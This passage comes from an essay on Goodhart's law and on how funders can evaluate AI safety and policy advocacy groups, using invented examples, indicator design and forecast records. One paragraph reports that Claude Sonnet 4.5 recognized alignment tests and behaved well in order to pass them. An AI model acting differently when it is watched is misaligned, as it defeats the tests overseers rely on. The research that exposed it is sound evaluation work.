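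Outsiders also have to take some of the replies on trust. 80,000 Hours shows its detailed evaluation to donors but doesn't publish the case studies, because they contain sensitive personal information. One reader offered evidence that anyone could check, which was that several of the organizations had made major changes of strategy and that 80,000 Hours had published its own mistakes. An organization that cared only about easy targets would have had little reason to do either. (The target that 80,000 Hours dropped in 2017 is another example.)

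### Organizations that achieve the opposite of their aim

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a more serious charge, that organizations sometimes bring about the opposite of what they want, which he calls "pessimization". This can happen when a movement's arguments and tools help people with other goals, or when its members come to depend on the problem because they would lose their prestige and perhaps their organization if somebody solved it. In Ngo's main example from AI safety, early advocates made people aware of how powerful AI could become but suggested little to do about it, and much of the interest went into founding companies that now race to build it.

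*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that such cases need no special explanation. Movements take on hard problems, often lose, and then appear to have been involved in the damage. Sometimes they make one large mistake that outweighs their good work. Popular movements also attract opportunists, such as businesspeople who invoked AI safety to raise money.

The essay also argues that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that make no mistakes. Campaigners who want to stop an oil refinery may need the support of people who love the countryside, and those people may later oppose a solar farm. But if the campaigners had turned them away, the refinery might have been built. The essay proposes comparing a movement with whatever would have replaced it instead. It argues that AI safety did much better by this standard, because the likely replacement was a group of optimists who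 would hardly have noticed the danger.

That comparison is fairer, but nobody can observe the replacement either, so the defence is about as hard to test as the charge. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes the field's part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a possible harm. Schmied still puts the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance at about 60%, with very little confidence in the number.

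Ngo accepted that the word could demoralize people and that they might use it to accuse one another, and said that it should count against the idea if its mechanisms can't be defined more precisely. The two sides are fairly close, since both think that small mistakes can do unusual damage in a field full of opponents. CeSIA's head offers a narrower explanation, that raising awareness backfires mainly when advocates don't ask for anything specific. An evaluator can check whether a group asks for something specific by reading its briefing papers.

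Pessimization can also happen without an indicator. The people who founded AI companies after hearing about the risks weren't trying to improve anyone's metric, so this history is not evidence of Goodharting even if Ngo is right about it. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Scott Alexander responds sensibly to a similar slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does". If a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, he writes, a hidden purpose is worth considering but isn't the only possible explanation.

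### What a manager can do with Goodhart's law

People who design indicators for a living have a similar complaint about Goodhart's law: it describes a problem but not how to solve it. Changelog's *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think* quotes the business writer Cedric Chin, who finds the law about as practical as the saying that only death and taxes are certain. Chin prefers a version that lists what people can do when under pressure to reach a number: improve the system, distort the system, or distort the data.

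*goodhart's law, slight return* treats worry about the law as a sign that managers don't trust the people they manage. In the forum thread *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, a practitioner defends the law as a warning to colleagues who expect to choose an indicator once and keep it forever. The practitioner adds that many people use indicators mainly to show they are doing a good job.

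The complaint is mostly fair. A director who hears "that's just Goodhart's law" doesn't learn which of Chin's three things the staff are doing. Staff who hold shorter meetings to fit more in are distorting the system, while staff who record a corridor chat as a meeting are distorting the data. An audit would catch the false records but not the short meetings, because those really took place.

### Four tests on an invented policy group

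Alder is an invented group that briefs legislators about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It reports the numbers of briefings and signatures to its funders. The other figures come from its calendar and meeting notes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings to legislators' offices | 60 | 120 |
| Briefings that explained the risk of losing control | 48 | 42 |
| Offices that came back with questions | 18 | 24 |
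| Meetings with civil servants | 60 | 20 |
| Legislators who signed its statement | 25 | 50 |

**Does the count rise while the content gets weaker?** Alder doubled its briefings, but the share that explained the risk fell from 80% to 35%, so fewer briefings explained it than before. This could still be a reasonable bet. Alder might say that it avoids frightening people at a first meeting, as some groups that worry about extinction do. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, though its head now considers that a mistake. If Alder is making a similar bet, it should explain the risk later. Of the 78 offices that didn't hear about the risk in the second year, 12 came back, and Alder explained it to only three of them.

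**Does effort move to whatever people count?** A shift in Alder's work is better evidence of this when only the counting has changed. An increase in briefings isn't suspicious in itself, because Alder may have learned that briefings work. In March of the second year, a funder introduced a new form and used it to ask only about meetings with legislators' offices. Alder's meetings with civil servants fell that month from five to one and stayed there, although the civil servants were drafting the government's AI rules. None of the five other explanations predicts that timing.

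**Do marginal cases look worse than average ones?** In the second year, 20% of the offices came back with questions. If the first 60 briefings would again have led 18 offices to come back, the additional 60 led only six to do so, or 10%. This is weaker evidence than the change in March, because the numbers are small enough for luck to explain much of the drop, and any group that expands sensibly will reach less promising offices.

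Giving What We Can has defended a falling average on these grounds. Aidan Whitfield explained that it once aspired to move 30 times what it spends but now aims to stay above five times, because insisting on 30 would probably mean passing up worthwhile activities. The reasoning is sound, but an average can still hide poor results from the latest spending, as Shah worries. Suppose a charity goes from spending £1 million and moving £30 million to spending £6 million and moving £36 million. It now moves six times what it spends, still above five, but each additional pound moved only £1.20. Alder's director should worry if the staff keep quoting the 20% after someone has asked about the last 60 briefings.

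**Did a bad result ever change a plan?** At the end of the first year, nine of Alder's 25 signatories voted to remove an audit requirement from an AI bill. Alder's next plan didn't mention the vote and doubled the target for signatures. A group that was waiting for slow results or facing strong opponents would have wanted to know why it had lost those nine. Teles and Schmitt consider an advocacy group's ability to adapt more important than any plan. An incompetent group might also have ignored the vote, but Alder's staff were capable enough to double both counts. If Alder had said it had learned from the vote, a funder could have asked what it stopped doing as a result.

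Together, the answers make it likely that Alder is chasing its briefing count. Industry lobbying might explain the nine votes, and slow politics might explain why there is no law yet, but neither explains what happened in March. Alder may still be doing some good, as the English hospitals did. More offices came back with questions in the second year than in the first. Its funder should ask whether the 60 additional briefings were worth losing 40 meetings with the people writing the rules.

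## Choosing indicators that are harder to satisfy without progress

The form Alder's funder used covered only meetings with legislators' offices, and Alder could hold more of them without getting any closer to its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models explains a change in its methods and offers a simple test for choosing better indicators. The team asks whether success on an indicator would make it more confident that it had made progress on the real goal, and if not, it looks for another indicator.

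Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of getting five bills introduced if it is making real progress and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident of progress should be only about 53% confident after hearing that the bills were introduced. Now suppose a committee has a 30% chance of approving a bill with its audit requirement intact if the campaign is making progress and a 3% chance if it isn't. Hearing only about that approval should raise the same person's confidence from 50% to about 91%.

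A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The team found versions that reproduced the activity more accurately, but it didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned far more by testing the tools on practical tasks. The tools often did worse than the team had predicted, and it then gave this research a lower priority.

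Manheim recommends two exercises before adopting an indicator. The first is to write down how raising it is supposed to bring about the goal, to see where that could fail. A school that rewards attendance, for instance, may fill its classrooms with pupils who sleep. The second, "pre-gaming", is to imagine how people could raise the indicator without doing any good, and then block the most likely ways. But designers who block too many can end up dictating how people work. If a school counts classroom hours, and then adds required hours for planning and for talking to colleagues, teachers can no longer decide which of these would help most.

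### Content checks and later steps

An easy safeguard is to pair each count with a check on content. Alder could have reported how many of its briefings explained the risk of losing control, alongside the total. This counters the causal variant of Goodharting, in which staff raise the indicator without advancing the goal, and it reduces the shift of effort towards counted work that the multitask model predicts. Somebody has to set a standard and read the briefing notes, ideally somebody who doesn't give the briefings. Staff can still game the check by adding one sentence about the risk to every talk, so a better standard might be whether the legislator's office asked a question about the risk afterwards.

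Organizations can also measure something further along the chain from activity to lower risk. This also counters causal Goodharting, because fewer steps remain that could fail, and it removes some of the error that accumulates across the steps. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of the AI company's past safety goals, includes one goal near the start of the chain and another further along.

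The first goal was for Anthropic to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic was highly confident that it would finish the report, so outsiders learned almost nothing when it did. Anthropic meant the report as a starting point but later decided not to set another goal on the subject, saying it had already begun a major project on data retention.

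Anthropic's second goal was to build a method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal. By October 2026, its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, usually in a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparisons covered only biological weapons. But Anthropic couldn't have met this goal just by writing a document, because outsiders' results set the standard.

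Later steps are slow and rare, which makes them poor guides for a young organization. In the committee vote example, a year without a vote should lower the undecided person's confidence only from 50% to about 42%, because even a campaign that was making progress would usually fail to get one. The group therefore needs earlier indicators as well. Later steps can also lack substance, as when a legislature passes a bill after removing its audits, so the group needs to check what each step actually contains.

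### Indicators that fail in different ways

Several indicators together can be more accurate than any of them alone. The foundation that scored 100 applications with as much noise as true value picked a winner with an expected value of about 1.8. Averaging four such scores with independent errors would cut the variance of the noise to a quarter and raise the winner's expected value to about 2.2, out of a possible 2.5. This counters regressional Goodharting. It also makes adversarial Goodharting take more work, since people have to find a way to raise each score.

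Much of the benefit disappears if the scores' errors are correlated. If half the noise variance in each score came from a source shared by all four, such as how well the applicant writes, the winner's expected value would be only about 2.0. Manheim makes a similar point about schools, where adding tests in more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating.

Google DeepMind describes a case in which a second kind of evidence exposed a fault in the first. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in order to pass them. More tests of the same kind would probably have had the same fault. Anthropic's researchers instead altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the tests, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

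For a policy group, signatures and meeting counts are a poor check on each other because staff can raise both by asking less of legislators. Voting records and interviews with civil servants would be a better pair. But each extra indicator can be gamed in new ways, and staff may no longer know what to concentrate on. Combining the indicators into one score makes gaming harder, but, as Manheim warns, it also makes gaming harder for the designers to notice, so it is usually better to report the numbers separately.

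### A close look at a random sample

A funder that can't examine all 120 of Alder's briefings could pick ten at random, read the notes and call the offices. If a fifth of the briefings were hollow, the sample would include at least one hollow one about 90% of the time. Alder's staff wouldn't know which briefings the funder would pick, so they would have to make all of them worthwhile. This discourages both adversarial Goodharting and false records.

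A sample with only good results deserves less trust than one with bad results. Even if about a quarter of all briefings achieved little, it would not be very surprising for all ten in a sample to turn out well. Random samples also tend to miss rare successes, which matters when a few cases account for most of the value. This is a good reason to investigate the most valuable cases and sample the rest, as 80,000 Hours did with career changes.

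The organization can undermine the exercise by choosing the sample or the interviewer, or by dismissing each awkward case as unusual. An inspection may also find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. Anthropic used to take a representative sample of the data it uses to shape Claude's behaviour and check it for conflicts with its published principles for the model. It reports that these checks found nothing its existing reviews were missing, so it stopped doing them routinely. That is a reasonable way to save effort if the existing reviews are good. An evaluator can test whether a clean result means much by planting a few bad cases in the sample and seeing whether the inspectors catch them.

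### Changing, withholding and weakening the target

People can't easily game an indicator they don't know about. A funder could tell a group what it hopes to see, but not which evidence it will examine. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for a single use, as with a new exam each year, because people gradually work out what is rewarded. The funder could also decide part of the measure afterwards, for example by ignoring a count that looks inflated, or choose indicators at random. If it randomly picks one of four indicators each year, a group that has inflated one of them benefits only a quarter of the time.

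All these methods mainly counter the adversarial variant. They don't make a noisy indicator more accurate, and they can easily seem unfair. A group that doesn't know how the funder will judge it can't learn much during the year. In December, the funder may pick whichever measure makes its past grants look wise. Manheim suggests fixing the random procedure in advance, which largely prevents this. Changing the measures often also makes it hard to compare one year with the next.

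A simpler approach is to reward any one count only weakly. The funder can ask for a minimum, say 40 briefings, and give no credit for more. This weakens the incentive to shift effort toward the count. It also guards against extremal Goodharting, because nobody has a reason to push the number far beyond the range where it was informative. But staff may relax once they reach the minimum, and a weak group may keep its grant for longer.

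Thresholds can also turn into targets. Manheim repeats an example from the safety specialist Steven Shorrock about limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now measure those hours and try to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may be more overworked than before.

Managers can remove the reward entirely and use the numbers only to see who needs help, but it is hard to keep the numbers to that use. According to Manheim, the UK introduced a phonics check to identify young schoolchildren at risk of reading problems, and it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. A charity that collects figures for its own use should therefore probably decide beforehand whether its funders will see them.

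### Rewriting a vague commitment

The same ideas apply to promises that campaigners ask companies to sign. In the seventh of the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children and proactively manage the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues scored this commitment by turning the first four items into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. They had no separate question for the last item, which is so broad that almost anything a company does could count as meeting it.

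They recommend that companies make future commitments that are specific, fit the company and can be checked by the public. They call a commitment specific if it states a definite goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it. The table applies this advice to the promise about trust and safety teams, for an imaginary company that signs on 1 July 2027.

| Recommendation | Wording in 2023 | Possible new wording |
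|---|---|---|
| A specific goal | "empowering trust and safety teams" | The company gives nobody outside it access to a new frontier model until the head of trust and safety approves in writing; only the chief executive can overrule a refusal |
| Evidence of completion | None | A published policy that grants this power, and a dated approval or overruling for every release |
| Tailoring to the company | The same text for all signatories | A company that only builds products on other companies' models lets the head of trust and safety withdraw a product |
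| Public reporting | None for this promise | By 1 January 2028, the company reports every release, delay and overruling, and describes how it made these decisions before it signed |

The description of earlier practice provides a baseline, though it is easy to overlook. If the head of trust and safety already had this power in June 2027, the signature changed nothing. Wang and colleagues propose a report after six months partly to clarify whether companies did anything they would not otherwise have done.

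The company could still get around the new text by appointing someone who approves everything. Readers couldn't detect this from a report with no delays, since the models might all have been safe. The phrase "nobody outside it" prevents the company from exempting a release by calling it a "preview", but it doesn't cover dangerous uses of a model inside the company, which would need a separate promise.

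Precision also has drawbacks for the campaign. Fewer companies will sign, and different texts for different companies are harder to compare. A company with a strong safety committee might fail the commitment because no single person holds the power. The campaign could accept equivalent arrangements, but it would then have to say who decides what is equivalent, or the text would be nearly as vague as before. Some of this precision is clearly feasible, since Wang and colleagues find that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of their recommendations.

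### Replacing "five bills introduced"

Larch is an invented group of six people who work on AI policy in one American state. Its target for 2027 is to have five bills introduced. Its theory of change is that a law will require independent audits of frontier models, the auditors will find dangerous faults, and developers will have to fix them.

In January the staff spend an hour listing ways to reach five bills introduced without making progress. They could split one bill into five parts, ask five legislators to file almost the same text, or help with bills that only commission studies. Nobody would have to be dishonest, and in a busy spring all three might look like good opportunities. The staff decide to record the number of bills introduced without setting a target for it, and they agree on four indicators with their board.

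| Indicator | Threshold | Date | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced that require independent audits, name an agency to enforce them and set a penalty | 1 | 1 March | A lawyer outside Larch |
| Committee votes in favour of such a bill with all three provisions intact | 1 | 31 May | Anyone, from public records |
| Sponsors from outside the lead sponsor's party | 2 | 31 May | Anyone, from public records |
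| Offices that can describe the audit requirement, out of 8 drawn at random from the 40 that Larch briefs | 3 | 30 June | An outside interviewer |

The first indicator adds a content check to the old count, and the second is further along the chain. The third could mislead for different reasons from the others, since a sponsor might sign as a favour to a colleague without reading the bill. The fourth uses a random sample of eight of the 40 offices. Larch set the threshold at three because, if half of the 40 understood the audits, the sample would include fewer than three that did only about 12% of the time.

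The board also writes down a rule. If no committee has approved the bill by 31 May and the interviews fall short in June, Larch will stop looking for sponsors and bills until it has rewritten its briefings and tested them on people who don't work on AI.

By 1 March, legislators have introduced three bills with Larch's help, and the lawyer finds that one of them meets the standard. Two sponsors from the other party join it in April. In May the committee's chair offers to hold a vote if Larch accepts voluntary audits. Under the old target, Larch could have agreed without losing credit for the bill, which counted once it was introduced. Under the new one, agreeing would make Larch miss its second threshold. It could still accept if it thought a weak law was worth having, but it would have to report the miss and give its reasons. Larch declines, and the committee does not vote on the bill.

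In June, staff in only two of the eight offices can describe the audit requirement, though several of the others remember having a pleasant meeting about AI. Larch has met two thresholds and missed two, so under the board's rule Larch's staff spend the summer working on their briefings. With the old target, they would have had three of the five bills and would probably have spent the summer looking for two more.

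These thresholds are still partly guesses, and Larch had an obvious interest in setting them low. Its board could have compared them with how often similar bills get through committee in that state, or asked outside forecasters for an estimate.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The board wrote its rule in January because it would have been much harder to agree on in June, after the staff had worked on the bill for months and the chair had been friendly. There is always some reason to think that next year will be better. A useful rule states the threshold, the date, who decides and what happens after a miss, which need not be closing the project. Google DeepMind gives its exploratory research about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a task that could validate what they have found and move on if they can't think of one.

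Legislative campaigns need more time than that, and a strict rule will end some good ones. Suppose a good campaign has a 50% chance of winning a committee vote in a given year, and a poor one has a 10% chance. A rule to stop after one year without winning a vote would end 90% of the poor campaigns but also half of the good ones. Waiting two years would end 81% of the poor campaigns and only a quarter of the good ones, but most of the poor ones would use up another year of salaries. The better choice depends on what else the staff could do with that year.

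Organizations also need to be able to change a goal for reasons they didn't foresee, without using this as an excuse for failure. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will strive to avoid making a goal less ambitious because it "simply can't execute", and it publishes a log of changes. In May 2026 it postponed part of a security study by four and a half months, saying it had moved the resources to more valuable security work. In October it retired an alignment goal soon after the target date. It admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended, and said it was reconsidering which goals would be most effective. Readers can see what changed, but a promise to "strive to avoid" still lets the company judge its own reasons after the event.

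A group can revise an intermediate goal even if nobody has been chasing an indicator. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms inside AI models. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's output may miss problems. Another was that Anthropic needed to investigate real incidents of its models misbehaving.

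Full understanding was always a means to safer AI, so it made sense to ask whether it was still the best one. Results within 18 months will also show sooner whether the new work is useful. The change could still be a mistake if the older research would have succeeded later. A Google DeepMind team that made a similar change a year earlier, after disappointing progress, concedes that more ambitious goals might work with time and investment.

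The team probably couldn't have written a rule years ago that anticipated these reasons. An organization can instead write down the assumptions behind each milestone and review them on a fixed date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that findings from audits of AI companies lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. All four of Larch's milestones rest on the assumption that the state is free to regulate AI developers. If Congress took that power away, Larch should drop them, even if it was doing well on them.

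### The cost of measuring

All of this takes time that staff could spend on the work itself. 80,000 Hours replaced its old count with two systems. The more detailed one took hundreds of hours to compile and lagged years behind the career changes it measured, and people still disagreed about the ratings. If Larch spent 5–10% of its staff time on evaluation, as 80,000 Hours did in some years, that would take 30–60% of one employee's time.

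Larch's four indicators take much less work. Two come from public records, and the lawyer and the interviewer might need five days between them. But quicker indicators cover narrower questions, and none of Larch's can show whether audits would find dangerous faults. Manheim advises spending time on an indicator in proportion to its importance and to the likelihood that people will manipulate it. By that standard, a foundation deciding on a $10 million grant should pay for interviews and samples, while a group of two people may need only one content check and a date for reviewing its plan.

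Extra indicators also give an organization more chances to find one that makes it look good. If each indicator independently has a 5% chance of rising impressively by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with ten indicators and 64% with 20. Larch could easily have told its donors about the two sponsors from the other party and left out the interviews. A hostile critic could do the reverse, since with enough indicators at least one will usually be falling.

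To prevent this, Larch could tell its donors in January that the committee vote matters most, and report all four results together in July. Donors would also have to read all four, because if they renew grants based on whichever result looks best, Larch's staff will learn to put that result first.

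## Forecasts and outside evaluation as checks

Larch looked for sponsors from the other party because it assumed they would make a committee vote more likely. It could have made that assumption testable by writing two forecasts. In January 2027, for example, its staff might have given the committee a 35% chance of approving an audit bill with all three provisions by the end of 2028 if two such sponsors signed on, and a 15% chance if they didn't. The difference of 20 percentage points would be the staff's estimate of how much reaching the milestone improves the bill's chances. If they couldn't estimate a difference, they would have little reason to spend the spring looking for sponsors.

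At the end of 2028, somebody scores the forecast. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two sponsors signed on, so the 35% forecast applies. It scores (0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42 if the committee has approved the bill and (0.35 − 0)² ≈ 0.12 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

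One score is very weak evidence about Larch's judgement. Even if 35% were the right figure, seven such bills in a row would all fail about 5% of the time. Nobody can score the 15% forecast, because the sponsors did sign on.

Both forecasts could also be accurate even if sponsors made no difference, because a bill that legislators already like attracts both sponsors and votes more easily. Larch would learn more by forecasting the results of its own choices, such as spending the spring finding sponsors or spending it briefing the committee. A funder with a dozen similar grantees could even assign the approaches by lot and compare the results.

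### How a popular milestone loses its value as evidence

Suppose 30% of campaigns for AI safety laws eventually succeed. In their first year, 80% of the successful campaigns and only 20% of the failed ones persuaded a legislator to introduce their bill. Then funders begin to ask for early introductions, and every campaign pursues one. The rates rise to 95% and 70%, but no additional campaign succeeds.

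| Out of 1,000 campaigns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns that reached the milestone | 240 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Failed campaigns that reached the milestone | 140 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Chance of success for a campaign that reached it | 240/380 ≈ 63% | 285/775 ≈ 37% |
| Chance of success for a campaign that missed it | 60/620 ≈ 10% | 15/225 ≈ 7% |

An early introduction used to raise a funder's estimate from 30% to 63%, but now raises it only to 37%. The number of introductions has doubled, from 380 to 775, so the campaigns' annual reports look much better than before, even if nobody faked anything.

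The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, which has fallen from 80/20 = 4 to 95/70 ≈ 1.4. A funder would now need four or five independent milestones of this quality to learn as much as it once learned from one. But missing the milestone is now a slightly worse sign than before, so the milestone could still serve as a minimum requirement.

Forecasts can reveal this loss if somebody keeps scoring them. A funder that still forecasts a 63% chance of success will find that only 37% of recent campaigns succeed. It has to score recent campaigns separately, though, because combining them with older ones would obscure the change.

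Pursuing a milestone can be worthwhile even if doing so makes the milestone weaker evidence of success. Suppose the extra introductions had helped 400 campaigns succeed instead of 300, and the rates were still 95% and 70%. An introduction would then raise the estimated chance of success only from 40% to 48%, making it a poor predictor of which campaigns will succeed, even though the extra introductions had helped a hundred more of them do so.

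### The record of forecasts attached to grants

Few advocacy groups work on enough bills to build a track record, but a large funder makes hundreds of grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited its staff to include predictions in their grant recommendations, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, left 115 without a verdict, and not yet assessed the other 487.

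The predictions were fairly well calibrated. Events given a 30% chance, for example, happened roughly 30% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them.

The average Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50%. Poor calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of that score. The main weakness was resolution, which measures how well predictions separate the things that happen from the things that don't, and which Prieto puts at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The square root of 0.037 is about 0.19, so the success rate in a typical group of similar predictions was about 19 percentage points above or below the overall rate of 51%. The probabilities staff gave roughly matched how often things happened, but staff often couldn't tell which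 grantees would deliver. They made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto doubts that spending much longer on each would be worth it.

The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have interpreted ambiguous results generously. The database covers only grants that Open Philanthropy approved, so it can't show whether the funder was right about the projects it turned down.

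The choice of events to forecast matters more for Goodhart's law. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee would hire analysts, whether an expert would think its work very good, and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Another forecast was that companies would make more than 20 new commitments to stop using eggs from caged hens, which would improve the lives of over 20 million hens "if implemented". That forecast can come true even if the companies never implement the commitments. None of the examples gives the probability of the same outcome without the grant. The record is therefore evidence that a funder can predict milestones moderately well, but not that reaching them has any further effect.

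The charity evaluator GiveWell found a similar pattern in its own forecasts. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than its researchers expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. Events given a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, but 25% of them occurred.

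Some of GiveWell's forecasts came due before anyone could check them. Its researchers had given a 60% chance that their April 2023 estimate would show a water-treatment grant meeting a standard of cost-effectiveness, but when that month came, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. They also noticed that both they and their grantees tended to be optimistic about timelines. Knowing about this tendency is useful to a funder when a policy group predicts that the law it wants will pass in two years.

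Coefficient Giving still reports that its grantmakers often predict the outcomes of grants, but it doesn't seem to have published a newer score. Its fund for other people's forecasting work has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though Coefficient Giving continues to make important forecasting grants through other funds.

Accurate forecasts may also do little to improve decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a forecaster who ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argues that forecasting hasn't proved very useful for the money it receives. Neither funder's review refutes this, since neither describes a grant that a forecast stopped or changed. GiveWell concluded that it still had a lot of work to do to make the exercise worthwhile. But writing down two numbers before a campaign takes very little effort, so even a small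 benefit would justify it.

### Outcomes that never resolve

A forecast has to be about something that somebody can later check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge. "AI companies will take safety more seriously by 2035" would have the same problem. A forecaster could make it checkable by predicting instead that at least three named companies will delay a release after an outside audit by that year.

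In Open Philanthropy's data, only 13% of predictions were for four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the short-range ones, probably because staff chose long-range questions they thought they could answer. Forecasting only such questions will leave out much of what an AI safety organization hopes to achieve.

A policy group can forecast whether a law will pass, whether auditors will find faults, and whether developers will fix them. The group can use these forecasts to check whether its theory of change is working up to the point where companies behave differently. A forecast about the last step, whether the new behaviour makes anyone safer, would never resolve because nobody can observe risk reduction, so that step remains a matter of argument.

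Forecasters can also change the outcome they are forecasting. If Larch had predicted an 80% chance of a committee vote on "an audit bill", it could have secured the vote by accepting the chair's offer of voluntary audits. Open Philanthropy's forecasters had even more influence over whether it renewed a grant, since they had a say in the decision. Some influence is welcome, because a funder wants its grantees to work hard for good outcomes. But a group that cares about its forecasting score may avoid ambitious attempts, since it can forecast a 5% chance of success, make no effort, and score well.

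### Tracing a group's part in a decision

After a government acts, an evaluator can try to work out whether a particular group contributed. Contribution tracing, a method from international development evaluation, uses the same arithmetic as the milestone example. The evaluator states a specific claim, lists the evidence that should exist if the claim is true, estimates how likely each item would be if the claim were false, and only then looks for the evidence.

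Suppose Alder, the invented group that briefs legislators, claims that its work led a ministry to add an AI incident-reporting requirement to its draft rules. The evaluator starts out 30% confident. Suppose the evaluator finds that the ministry added the requirement after Alder's first meeting with its officials. This is 95% likely if the claim is true, but 60% likely even if it is false, so it raises the evaluator's confidence only to about 40%. Stronger evidence would be an early draft that contains Alder's unusual definition of an incident, including a mistake that Alder later corrected. This is perhaps 40% likely if the claim is true and 2% likely if it is false. Finding it would raise confidence from 30% to about 90%, and not finding it would lower confidence only to about 21%.

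These probabilities are guesses, and an evaluator who sets them after seeing the evidence can justify almost any answer. Writing them down first at least lets Alder's critics object to a particular number.

The officials who wrote the rules can supply much of the evidence. The interviewer should first ask what led them to add the duty and whom they consulted, and mention Alder only later. If an official names Alder without a prompt, that is stronger evidence than polite agreement that its briefing was helpful. But officials have reasons to shade the story, since few want to say that a campaign group wrote their policy, and some will want the credit themselves. A lobbyist on the other side may be a better witness, because an opponent who complains that Alder got the duty into the draft has no obvious motive to flatter Alder.

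### Judging the advocates instead of the campaign

Even if funders knew exactly why one campaign succeeded, they would still know little about whether to fund the next. In a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders may do better to evaluate advocates over many years instead of individual acts of advocacy.

Teles and Schmitt think an evaluator should work more like an intelligence analyst than a scientist. They advise grant officers to stay close to the politics, as the staff of many conservative American foundations did, and to read what their grantees write instead of asking for special reports and metrics. Grant officers should also look for a record of reorganizing when a tactic stops working, and find out whom policymakers and other advocates take seriously, though groups competing for the same money may judge each other too harshly and friends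 may be too kind. Teles and Schmitt would keep watching after a victory, because the American tax reform of 1986 seemed momentous when it passed, but later politicians undid it bit by bit.

The main reason for this long view is luck. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. An advocate has to have a bullet ready, but whether it ever fires depends mostly on chance. A group that gets a bill passed may have had a terrible strategy and been lucky.

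A rough calculation shows how slowly a group's record reveals its skill. Suppose a good group has a 10% chance of an important win each year and a mediocre one has a 5% chance. Over five years, the good group has a 41% chance of at least one win and the mediocre one has a 23% chance. A funder who initially thought a group equally likely to be good or mediocre would be only about 64% confident that it was good after seeing at least one win in that time. With 20 groups, the funder could expect about ten wins in five years if all were good and about five if all were mediocre, though luck would typically move those totals by two or three. The funder could therefore learn something about how well it chooses groups while remaining quite unsure about any one of them. This supports Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge a whole portfolio of grants together.

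Three evaluators from the Walton Family Foundation, Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, disagreed in a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In their experience, advocacy groups can state in advance what they will do and what results should follow, and a funder can check both against independent data. Their example is a group that published reports on the quality of teaching in American schools. For one report, the expected results were media coverage and then downloads. The US education secretary also cited the report in public, as he had an earlier one.

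The example does little to support their view. Downloads are one of the "vanity metrics" that Teles complains about in the later interview, and a report can attract many readers without changing any schools. The secretary's citations are better evidence, though they show only what he found useful to say and leave open what he would have done without the reports.

Still, as Holley, Carr and King point out, if evaluation depends on a grant officer's trained judgement, nobody can easily tell when that judgement is bad. An officer could favor the wrong groups for ten years and attribute every loss to political conditions. A framework in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* is meant to support such judgement by having funders rate each project on nine conditions, from effective champions to good timing. These ratings make an officer's reasoning visible, but somebody still has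 to check them against results.

Forecasts could help funders check a grant officer's impressions. The Walton evaluators require every performance measure to specify who will achieve what, how much of it, by when, and how anyone will know, and a forecast needs nearly the same details. An officer who thinks a group is unusually adaptable could give a 70% chance that it will drop at least one of its three main tactics within two years, or a 60% chance that officials will name it when an interviewer asks whose advice they trust. After 50 grants, the funder would have some idea of how reliable the officer's impressions are.

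### Outside evaluators and funders

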